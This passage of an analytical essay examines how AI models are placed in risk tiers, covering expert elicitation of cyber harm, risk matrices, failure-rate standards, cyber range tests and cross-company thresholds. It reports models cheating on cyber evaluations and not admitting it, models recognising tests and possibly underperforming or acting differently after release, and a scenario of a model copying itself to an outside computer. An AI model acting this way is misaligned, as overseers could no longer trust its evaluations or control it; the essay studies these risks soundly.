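Finally, a computer combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Each round uses only one expert's ranges because someone who is pessimistic about one stage may be pessimistic about the others. The output is a spread of possible values for the average annual loss. It can support claims such as "we are 90% confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year", which a regulator could compare with a limit.

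An example, again with invented numbers, shows why the quantities should be considered together. Twenty gangs each make five attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success, for $20 million in total. AI then attracts four more gangs, lets every gang make a sixth attempt and raises the success rate to 15%. The total more than doubles, to 24 × 6 × 0.15 × $2 million = $43.2 million, although no single quantity rises by more than half. A test of hacking skill would mostly pick up the change in the success rate.

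### What the cyber models found

In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues estimated that AI with the abilities of October 2025 already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk increased most for amateur phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages. An AI that could solve every task in both tests would raise the risk much further. No single quantity drove the increases across all scenarios.

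The October 2025 estimates are already out of date. They were made well before Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, when the best results were 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% in BountyBench. The study is still useful for judging the method.

In two scenarios, espionage by elite hackers and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk went down. The simulated experts gave a plausible reason, that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the drop, however, was probably an artefact. The method calculates the average of an open-ended quantity, such as damage, as

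average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $21 million, the average is $5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average drops to $2 million and the risk seems to fall by more than half. The researchers noticed this kind of narrowing in both scenarios.

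A comparison of human and simulated experts was possible only for the small-business scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. If each tier covered a tenfold range of risk, the choice of experts alone could move a model by a whole tier.

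The humans were not always reliable either. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate a third its size. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The method is also more informative about the average year than about rare catastrophes, and they expect it to underestimate the total where a few huge losses dominate.

Still, the numbers let people check who was wrong. One model predicts that "double extortion" attacks, in which a gang both locks and steals a victim's data, will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to detect a rise that large, although they would struggle to prove that AI caused it.

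### What sorting into bands loses

Sorting even a good estimate into a tier loses information. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that gives each combination of likelihood band and severity band a rating such as low, medium or high.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can share a rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Two people can also rate the same risk differently, because they have to judge which severity band an uncertain outcome belongs in.

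Suppose a standard puts all events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people in one severity band, and draws a likelihood boundary at 1%.

| | Chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9% | 9,000 | 81 | Lower |
| Model B | 2% | 1,100 | 22 | Higher |

Model B gets the higher tier, although Model A has nearly four times as many expected deaths. The tiers also reward the less effective safeguard. Reducing Model B's chance of disaster to 0.99% would move it down a tier and prevent about 11 expected deaths, while reducing Model A's to 0.1% would prevent 72 without changing its tier.

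Matrices do worst when frequent events are mild and severe events are rare, which is common where people have already worked to prevent disasters. For example, a matrix might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1, with a boundary at 0.5 on each scale, and be used for hazards whose two scores always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it as a low risk. One with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is high on one scale, so it is rated medium. Multiplying the scores gives 0.14 for the "low" risk and only 0.065 for the "medium" one. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so ranking the hazards at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

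Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in data on twelve infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were rarer. The "low" band covered a thousandfold range of risk, but infections in the higher band still carried more risk than those in the lower one. The matrix ranked risks incorrectly only after the researchers added artificial data points that followed the same pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

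A standard could avoid the mistake with Models A and B by drawing its boundary at, say, 50 expected deaths. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing 81 million people also comes to 81 expected deaths, and many people would consider it worse than Model A. When regulators in other industries limit deaths, they more often set several limits, each pairing a number of deaths with a maximum probability. These limits vary widely across the industries and countries in a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the maximum ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Whichever boundary a standard uses, companies should publish the estimate next to the tier, so that readers have the information the tier leaves out.

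### Tiers based on failure rates

Nuclear regulators have long set limits as probabilities. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US operators must show that the chance of reactor failure is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. France's limit is ten times stricter, and Britain relies more on case-by-case arguments that an operator has reduced the risk as far as practicable. In each country the regulator, not the operator, decides what level of risk is acceptable.

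IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, goes further and defines whole tiers by probability. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) describe how reliably a safeguard works, such as a system that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. For safeguards that plants need no more than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed |
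|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Severity affects which level the operator chooses. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, and an explosion would be so bad that the operator accepts only one in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in 2,000 emergencies, so it has to meet SIL 3.

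Engineers can check this because valves and sensors fail at fairly steady rates, which manufacturers learn from tests and years of service. For example, a valve might develop a hidden fault once a century on average. If the operator tests it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the chance that the valve is broken at any given moment is roughly 0.01 × ½ = 0.5%, within the range for SIL 2. Monthly tests lower the chance to about 0.04%, within the range for SIL 3.

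The filter on our hospital-hacking model does not have a steady failure rate like the valve's, because attackers look for weaknesses in it and share what they find. Even if the filter missed only one attempt in 1,000, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through.

IEC 61508 relies on failure rates for only some parts of a system. Software does not wear out as a valve does, so for software the standard mainly requires more rigorous development and testing methods at higher levels. An AI standard could similarly use measured rates for the parts that have them, such as how often a monitoring system goes offline, and prescribe methods for the rest.

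### Loss of control and harm to rights

Some risks may never have useful failure rates. Caputo and colleagues write that the severity of losing control of an AI is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. They also consider damage to fundamental rights inherently qualitative. A company that put the chance of losing control at 0.3% a year could be accused of false precision, since the figure would be an opinion that looked like a measurement.

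Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase damage, almost any outcome will fit. If it predicts a tenfold increase and damage doesn't rise, it has to explain why. With numbers, experts can also see exactly where they disagree, and they can give a range to show how unsure they are.

This reply works well for cybercrime, which produces new data every year. It is weaker for loss of control, because a forecast of 0.3% a year could be badly wrong for decades before anyone could tell. Murray and colleagues believe their method can cover loss of control, but have so far tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

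The width of the range of expert estimates could help to decide when to use a number. Suppose the boundaries between three tiers are one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year, and expert estimates of the chance of losing control of a model range from one in a million to one in ten. The estimates span all three tiers, so they can't be used to choose one for the model. It would be more useful to test whether a scenario is possible, such as the model copying itself to an outside computer and continuing to run there.

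Harm to rights raises a different problem that better data would not solve. Even if a government knew exactly how many people a surveillance system would wrongly put under suspicion, it would have no agreed way to convert that number into deaths or dollars. It could still set a separate limit for this harm, much as US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons (an example from Koessler and colleagues). The government could instead define the tiers by scenario, with the top tier for a model that lets a government identify and track all its critics. A shared standard can use different bases for different risks, as long as each tier is labelled with the basis it uses.

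## How reliably can testing place a model in a tier?

Whichever basis a standard uses, most of the evidence for placing a model in a tier comes from tests of its abilities. A model that breaks into a practice network evidently has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. Caputo and colleagues therefore describe capability tests as lower bounds on a model's abilities. Assigning a tier requires something closer to an upper bound, because the company has to know the most an attacker could get out of the model.

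Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cyber test runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Testers therefore have to check how a model got its result.

### Choosing a test

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so the company built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. A tier boundary at 50% would put the model in the higher tier on the old flaws and the lower tier on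 the new ones.

The security company Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Human judgments of difficulty evidently do not reliably predict which tasks a model can solve, which is a problem for any tier defined as "can solve hard tasks".

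A test also becomes less informative once the best models solve nearly everything in it, because their scores no longer distinguish them or show how far past the boundary they are. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, rejected Cybench as an indicator because the top score had reached about 93%. They also wanted tests that outsiders had replicated and that resembled real attacks.

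Scores from tests with the same name are not necessarily comparable. Anterola and colleagues report a top success rate of about 20% on the full CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software. A standard would have to specify both the tasks and the harness (the software that lets the model use tools and act on the network).

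Anterola and colleagues chose The Last Ones (TLO), a simulated attack on a company network that AISI built. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. TLO is closer to a real attack than a set of separate puzzles because the model has to combine many skills in sequence. But nobody outside AISI has replicated the results yet.

### How much the model can spend

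Testers usually cap the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a model can read and write during a task. The UK's AI Security Institute raised the caps on seven benchmarks and found that success rates rose by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models, which matter most, gained more than older ones, so a low cap understates their abilities more.

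On TLO, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and Anterola and colleagues report no sign of levelling off. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* likewise found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

That token budget is small in dollars. In a later AISI test, a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so 100 million would cost about $230. A gang hoping for a million-dollar ransom would probably spend more than that.

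Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes an average of 16 steps with 10 million tokens and 22 with 100 million. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds six steps, the model would complete all 32 with about 4.6 billion tokens, which would cost around $11,000 at the same price. A test that stopped at 100 million tokens would probably record repeated failures.

Comparing models still requires a fixed budget, since otherwise the company that spent less on testing would get the lower tier. But testers could test each model at several fixed budgets and report all the results. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, suggests that a raw score is good enough where extra spending barely changes it. Where spending makes a large difference, the measure has to account for it.

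### A trigger based on one completed attack

Anterola and colleagues propose triggering stronger safeguards when a model's rate of full TLO completions is "distinguishable from zero" with a budget of 100 million tokens. Testers fix the harness and the number of trials in advance. This is the lowest of several planned triggers. The higher ones cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended networks.

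They judge whether a success rate is distinguishable from zero using a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate which true rates could plausibly have produced the observed result. The table shows the completions they report, and the intervals are calculated from those.

| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the true rate | Triggers safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | No |
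| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Yes |

The rule requires the lower end of the interval to be above zero, which amounts to requiring at least one success. Anterola and colleagues chose it so that a single lucky run would not trigger the safeguards, but a single success is enough to rule out a true rate of zero, because a model with that rate never succeeds. With one success in ten runs, the lower end is 0.25%, and the model triggers the safeguards.

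How strict that is depends on the number of trials:

| True success rate | Chance of triggering in 10 trials | In 20 trials | In 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Registering the number of trials in advance prevents a company from stopping when it likes the result, but not from choosing a small number. A company that wants to avoid the higher tier could register ten trials, run all ten, and have a 60% chance of seeing no successes from a model with a 5% success rate. A shared standard would have to set the same number of trials for everyone.

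Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but ten failures can't establish that, since the true rate could be as high as about 30%. Supporting the claim would take 59 failures in a row, which a model with a 5% success rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing. At $230 each, those 59 runs would cost about $14,000, which is very little for a company that trains such models. Opus 4.6 also completed only 16 of the 32 steps on average, against 22 for each of the other two models, which is further evidence that it was weaker, but the rule doesn't take this into account.

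The scores also don't firmly rank the models that passed. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good, a split at least as uneven as two successes to six would occur about 17% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are even harder to separate, although the rule puts them on opposite sides of the line. If they were equally good and had two successes between them, one model would have both successes 47% of the time.

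The comparison also mixes model versions. Mythos Preview had three completions in ten attempts when AISI first tested it, in April. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the six completions came from a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model), tested in May. GPT-5.5 had three completions in that round, not the two in the table, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

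A rule could instead require the lower end of the interval to be above 5%, which takes three completions in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would then fall below the line with its earlier score and above it with its May score. A model with a true completion rate of 20% would fall below the line about two times in three, which seems too lenient for a safety rule.

The "at least one completion" rule is easier to defend as a deliberate precaution. Attackers can retry, and if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success, provided that defenders don't react in between. Anterola and colleagues also argue that people will dispute a threshold of zero less than one at any particular percentage, and no model had completed TLO before 2026. These are good reasons to keep the rule, but with a larger, fixed number of trials and without suggesting that it filters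 out luck.

### From a practice network to a real one

TLO has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Failures can also mislead. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, another AISI simulation, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result was little evidence about its skill with industrial ones. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

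AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two models had solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than TLO and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the models only the goal, which was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

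Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A dozen trials are enough when the results are this lopsided, since 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions. Success rates no longer separate the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

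The conditions matter a great deal for what the result means outside the laboratory. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several that made the attack easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
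- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they had no passwords.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that organisations accumulate. Some of these differences could make a real network easier to attack. AISI treats the results as a minimum because it thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

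Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. His warning is relevant to our hospitals, but it doesn't include a probability. To estimate one from the 12 out of 12 result, someone would have to know how many hospitals resemble Zero Energy and how many have staff watching for intruders at night.

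AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This is useful outside support for a capability tier, but the test did not measure how well the safeguards work, because AISI had turned them off.

### When the evidence is unclear

Companies often have to act before they can settle which tier a model belongs in. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out that the risk from biological and chemical weapons required them. OpenAI began strengthening its biological safeguards that June, as its models approached the High threshold. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk without definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

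OpenAI followed the same pattern with Astra in August 2026. The company had only a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments when it announced that the model might be Critical. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

OpenAI took 25 more days to confirm the rating. In that time it collected further evidence, including results from the new version of ExploitBench. That test was meant to cover known flaws, but Astra found two previously unknown ones and used them in an attack. OpenAI considered this together with Astra's attacks on the protected browser and operating system.

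Acting early makes sense because a company that is too cautious loses time and money but can relax its safeguards later. If it is not cautious enough, its weights may be stolen before it tightens its safeguards. But precautionary ratings make tiers harder to compare, because "high" can mean either that a company found the ability or that it failed to rule it out. Companies should state which they mean.

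### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The AI testing organisation Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in such tests and act differently after release. In a capability test, a model could do badly on purpose.

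A model may suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness affects Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. Until someone measures the effect, good behaviour in a test is weak grounds for placing a model in a lower tier. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings so they can look for suspicions the models don't put into words.

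### How large should the safety buffer be?

Caputo and colleagues would match the safety buffer to the measurement error, but they give no formula. One way to size the buffer is to add up the separate sources of error. As an invented example, suppose the higher tier starts at a 40% success rate on the practice network, and a model succeeds in 12 of 40 trials, or 30%. The 95% interval reaches up to about 47%, so the model could belong in the higher tier and have scored below 40% by chance. With 120 successes in 400 trials, the interval reaches only about 35%.

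Running more trials doesn't correct for poor tools or a small token budget. If better tools and more tokens have typically raised scores by 10 percentage points, the company should add 10 points to the 35% as a buffer, which puts the model in the higher tier at 45%. If the testers can show that such improvements now add only 3 points, the total is 38% and the model stays in the lower tier. Caputo and colleagues would require stronger evidence to shrink the buffer in the higher tiers.

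The TLO trigger can't include a buffer of this kind, because a success rate can't be lower than zero. Testers could instead use the average number of steps a model completes, and apply the safeguards if it regularly completes most of them.

### When to classify a model again

A new version of a model can need a new classification. About a month after AISI published its first results, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not. In October 2024 AISI listed changes after release that call for new tests, including new tools such as web search, the ability to handle longer texts, and letting customers train the model further.

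Some problems appear only when a model is in use. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Findings from monitoring a model in use should therefore count as evidence about its tier.

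If the model stays the same but the threat changes, such as when a skilled new group of attackers appears, Caputo and colleagues suggest combining the old test results with the new information. A new technique that improves many older models at once is harder to deal with. For that case, they suggest grouping models that used similar amounts of computing power and data, and testing one from each group, although nobody has established that models in the same group improve by similar amounts.

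A standard could also give every classification an expiry date, so that companies review it even if they have noticed no change. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC similarly advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

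## Can different companies' thresholds be put on one scale?

Companies' thresholds describe different things, so better tests alone would not make them comparable. OpenAI defines its High threshold for cyber risk by an ability, such as automating whole attacks on well-protected targets, while Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by a result, giving enough help with major cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model could have the ability without producing the result, for instance if only vetted security firms could use it.

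In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed translating companies' thresholds into common units: expected harm per year for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the pace of progress for automated AI research. In each area they want a shared trigger that any company may make stricter but none may loosen.

### Cyberattacks in dollars

The translation is a simplified version of Murray and colleagues' six-step method. For each type of attack, analysts multiply attacks per year, chance of success and harm per success, once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm the model adds. They sum the differences over all types of attack and scale the result by how the company releases the model:

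added harm = release factor × sum of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

The release factor is 1 if anyone can use the model over the internet, and lower if the company restricts access. It can be higher than 1 if the weights are downloadable, because anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, as their baseline for a world without AI. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and then estimate how much a model as skilled as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each.

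In phishing, for example, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They also assume that AI adds 16 million attempts (20% more), of which 12% succeed. At the same cost per success, the 1.92 million extra successes add $19.2 billion of harm.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Damage per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
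|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 20 million | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 500,000 | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
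| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
| Four types of elite attack | 3,272 | $50 million to $10 billion | 2% to 5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

The release factors change this total enormously. The range in the last column comes from the uncertainty about the $500 billion.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range |
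|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

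Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion, a figure from California's AI law, SB 53. To keep harm below that, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what they would have under public access. Blocking 98% of the harm would still leave $1.36 billion.

They break the release factor into parts an auditor could measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of criminal gangs get past the identity check for our hospital-hacking model. Filters remove half of the model's useful skill, usage limits halve the number of attacks the gangs can run, and monitoring misses 40% of those attacks. The gangs' exposure is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1% of the public level. If leaks through stolen accounts or stolen weights add another half a percentage point, the company is right around the limit, however good its identity check is.

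### Which of the cyber conclusions survive?

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers in the ten rows to add up to $500 billion and that the release factors are their own guesses. They make strong claims only about public access, which they say exceeds the benchmark wherever in the interval the true cost of cybercrime falls.

That conclusion holds up well. Their model leaves out defensive uses of AI, such as finding and patching flaws. These matter most for the low-skill crimes in the first four rows, which make up about 73% of the total. But even if defenders cancelled out all of the added low-skill crime, $18.25 billion would remain. And if the entire cost of cybercrime were only the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, public access would still add about $2.3 billion.

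The total could also be too low. The formula compares all attacks with and without AI, but the worked figures include only the extra attempts. They therefore leave out any added harm from AI making the original 80 million phishing attempts more successful. If the original attempts in the first six rows succeeded as often as the extra ones, the total would be about $164 billion.

The conclusion does depend on the number of extra attempts, which is also a guess. That guess would have to be nearly 70 times too high for the true total to fall below $1 billion. That seems unlikely, but mainly because the threshold is so low. One billion dollars is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so any widely available model that makes cybercrime 0.2% worse crosses it. The threshold can't sort models into tiers because nearly every capable model would exceed it.

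The figures also depend little on hacking skill. The 60% success rate against large firms is Mythos Preview's completion rate on The Last Ones, a practice network without active defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimated this rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gave 8.4%. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion. A model that never completed the practice attack would still add $49.9 billion. It would stay below their proposed trigger, which requires at least one completion, even though that amount is almost fifty times the dollar benchmark. The dollar calculation would not justify this trigger, but they say the trigger does not depend on it.

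The $67.9 billion also differs from what the law measures. It is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, whereas SB 53 is concerned with single incidents that do more than $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In the worked figures, only two types of attack do more than $1 billion of damage per success on average, and public access to the model would add about 0.0026 such successes a year, or one every 380 years. The model is therefore 68 times over the limit if the limit applies to total yearly losses, but a remote risk if it applies to single incidents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough reference. A regulator would have to choose between the two readings, because a limit on total losses and a limit on catastrophes require different safeguards.

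The result for vetted users is much less certain. It assumes that vetting cuts low-skill criminals' access to 0.1% of the public level, but elite state hackers' access only to 9%, because a state can set up a convincing front company. If attackers got through a little over three times as often as assumed, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. Nobody has published the measurements needed to check these assumptions, such as how often identity checks accept false documents or how often users get around the filters.

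The method is therefore more useful for deciding what auditors should measure than for setting a limit in dollars. It also provides a good reason to include the release condition in a shared tier, because a "High" rating means little to a hospital that doesn't know whether criminals can use the model.

### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties instead of dollars, but they don't give a numerical estimate. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. As in the cyber model, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

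AI mostly helps with information, while the hardest stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and all the other stages together succeed 1% of the time, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would only double the overall chance, while one that raised the combined success rate of the other stages to 10% would multiply it by ten. A high score on a test of biological knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to the overall risk. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, since an attacker may have several ways to complete a difficult stage, and laboratory automation is lowering some practical barriers.

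The existing evidence is mixed. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%. In Anthropic's trials, which came closer to covering a whole attack, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just below a warning level that Anthropic had set at 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected the trial and given less help than it could.

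The deeper problem is that there is almost no data to check estimates of biological risk against. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that experts have to use their judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of casualties. The cyber figures also rely heavily on guesses, but insurers and police forces collect data that could correct them.

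Anterola and colleagues therefore list what a biological threshold would need:

- a test that covers the whole attack, that outsiders have replicated, and that the best models have not already mastered
- expert estimates, with margins of error, of how much AI helps at each stage, above all with obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it
- a way to measure progress on delivery, for which they found no suitable test

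With this evidence, a simulation could estimate how much a model multiplies the chance of a successful attack. The threshold might apply if the 90th percentile of these estimates exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as 2. The extra help would have to come at the difficult practical stages, because otherwise a model could trigger the threshold just by being good at planning. A European research consortium led by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, is working on some of the missing evidence.

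Similar wording alone does not show that companies' thresholds are comparable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their lower biological thresholds similarly, but in April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the company's own threshold.

Anthropic has also since changed its upper threshold. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic admitted that many models already met this wording if it was read literally, but said the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. On 26 May, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold to require that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thinks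 its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

The new wording is clearer, and Anthropic had announced that a revision was likely, but models that arguably met the old threshold do not meet the new one. Anterola and colleagues' comparison, dated 20 July, still quotes the old wording. A shared scale built on companies' own definitions would need updating every time one of them edited its policy.

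### The pace of AI research

AI that automates AI research could lead to many kinds of disaster, and there is no precedent from which to estimate their likelihood. Anterola and colleagues therefore leave harm out of this threshold and measure how quickly a company's models are improving. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Score each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of varying difficulty and can take in new ones as models master the old.
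2. Calculate the company's normal rate of improvement over a fixed period in the past.
3. Compare the newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier. The company crosses the threshold if it has improved at least five times as fast as normal.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the normal speed for "several months", whereas Anthropic's requires only a doubling of speed. Anterola and colleagues point out that the two can amount to the same gain. At double speed, a company makes two years of progress in one year, a gain of 12 months. At five times the normal speed, it makes 15 months of progress in three months, also a gain of 12 months. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating" and gives no number, so it is compatible with either.

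The gains are equal only if "several" means three and both companies use the same baseline. The triggers also differ, because a company that kept going at double speed for five years would gain five extra years of progress without ever crossing the common threshold. Anterola and colleagues chose the less demanding rule because every company should be able to accept it, but such a rule may rarely apply.

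They tried it on Mythos Preview, using the version of the index that Anthropic calculates itself. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, a gain equivalent to 43.6 points a year. The normal rate, measured from March 2024 to early 2025, was 16.4 points a year, so Anthropic was improving about 2.7 times as fast. To reach five times the normal rate, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

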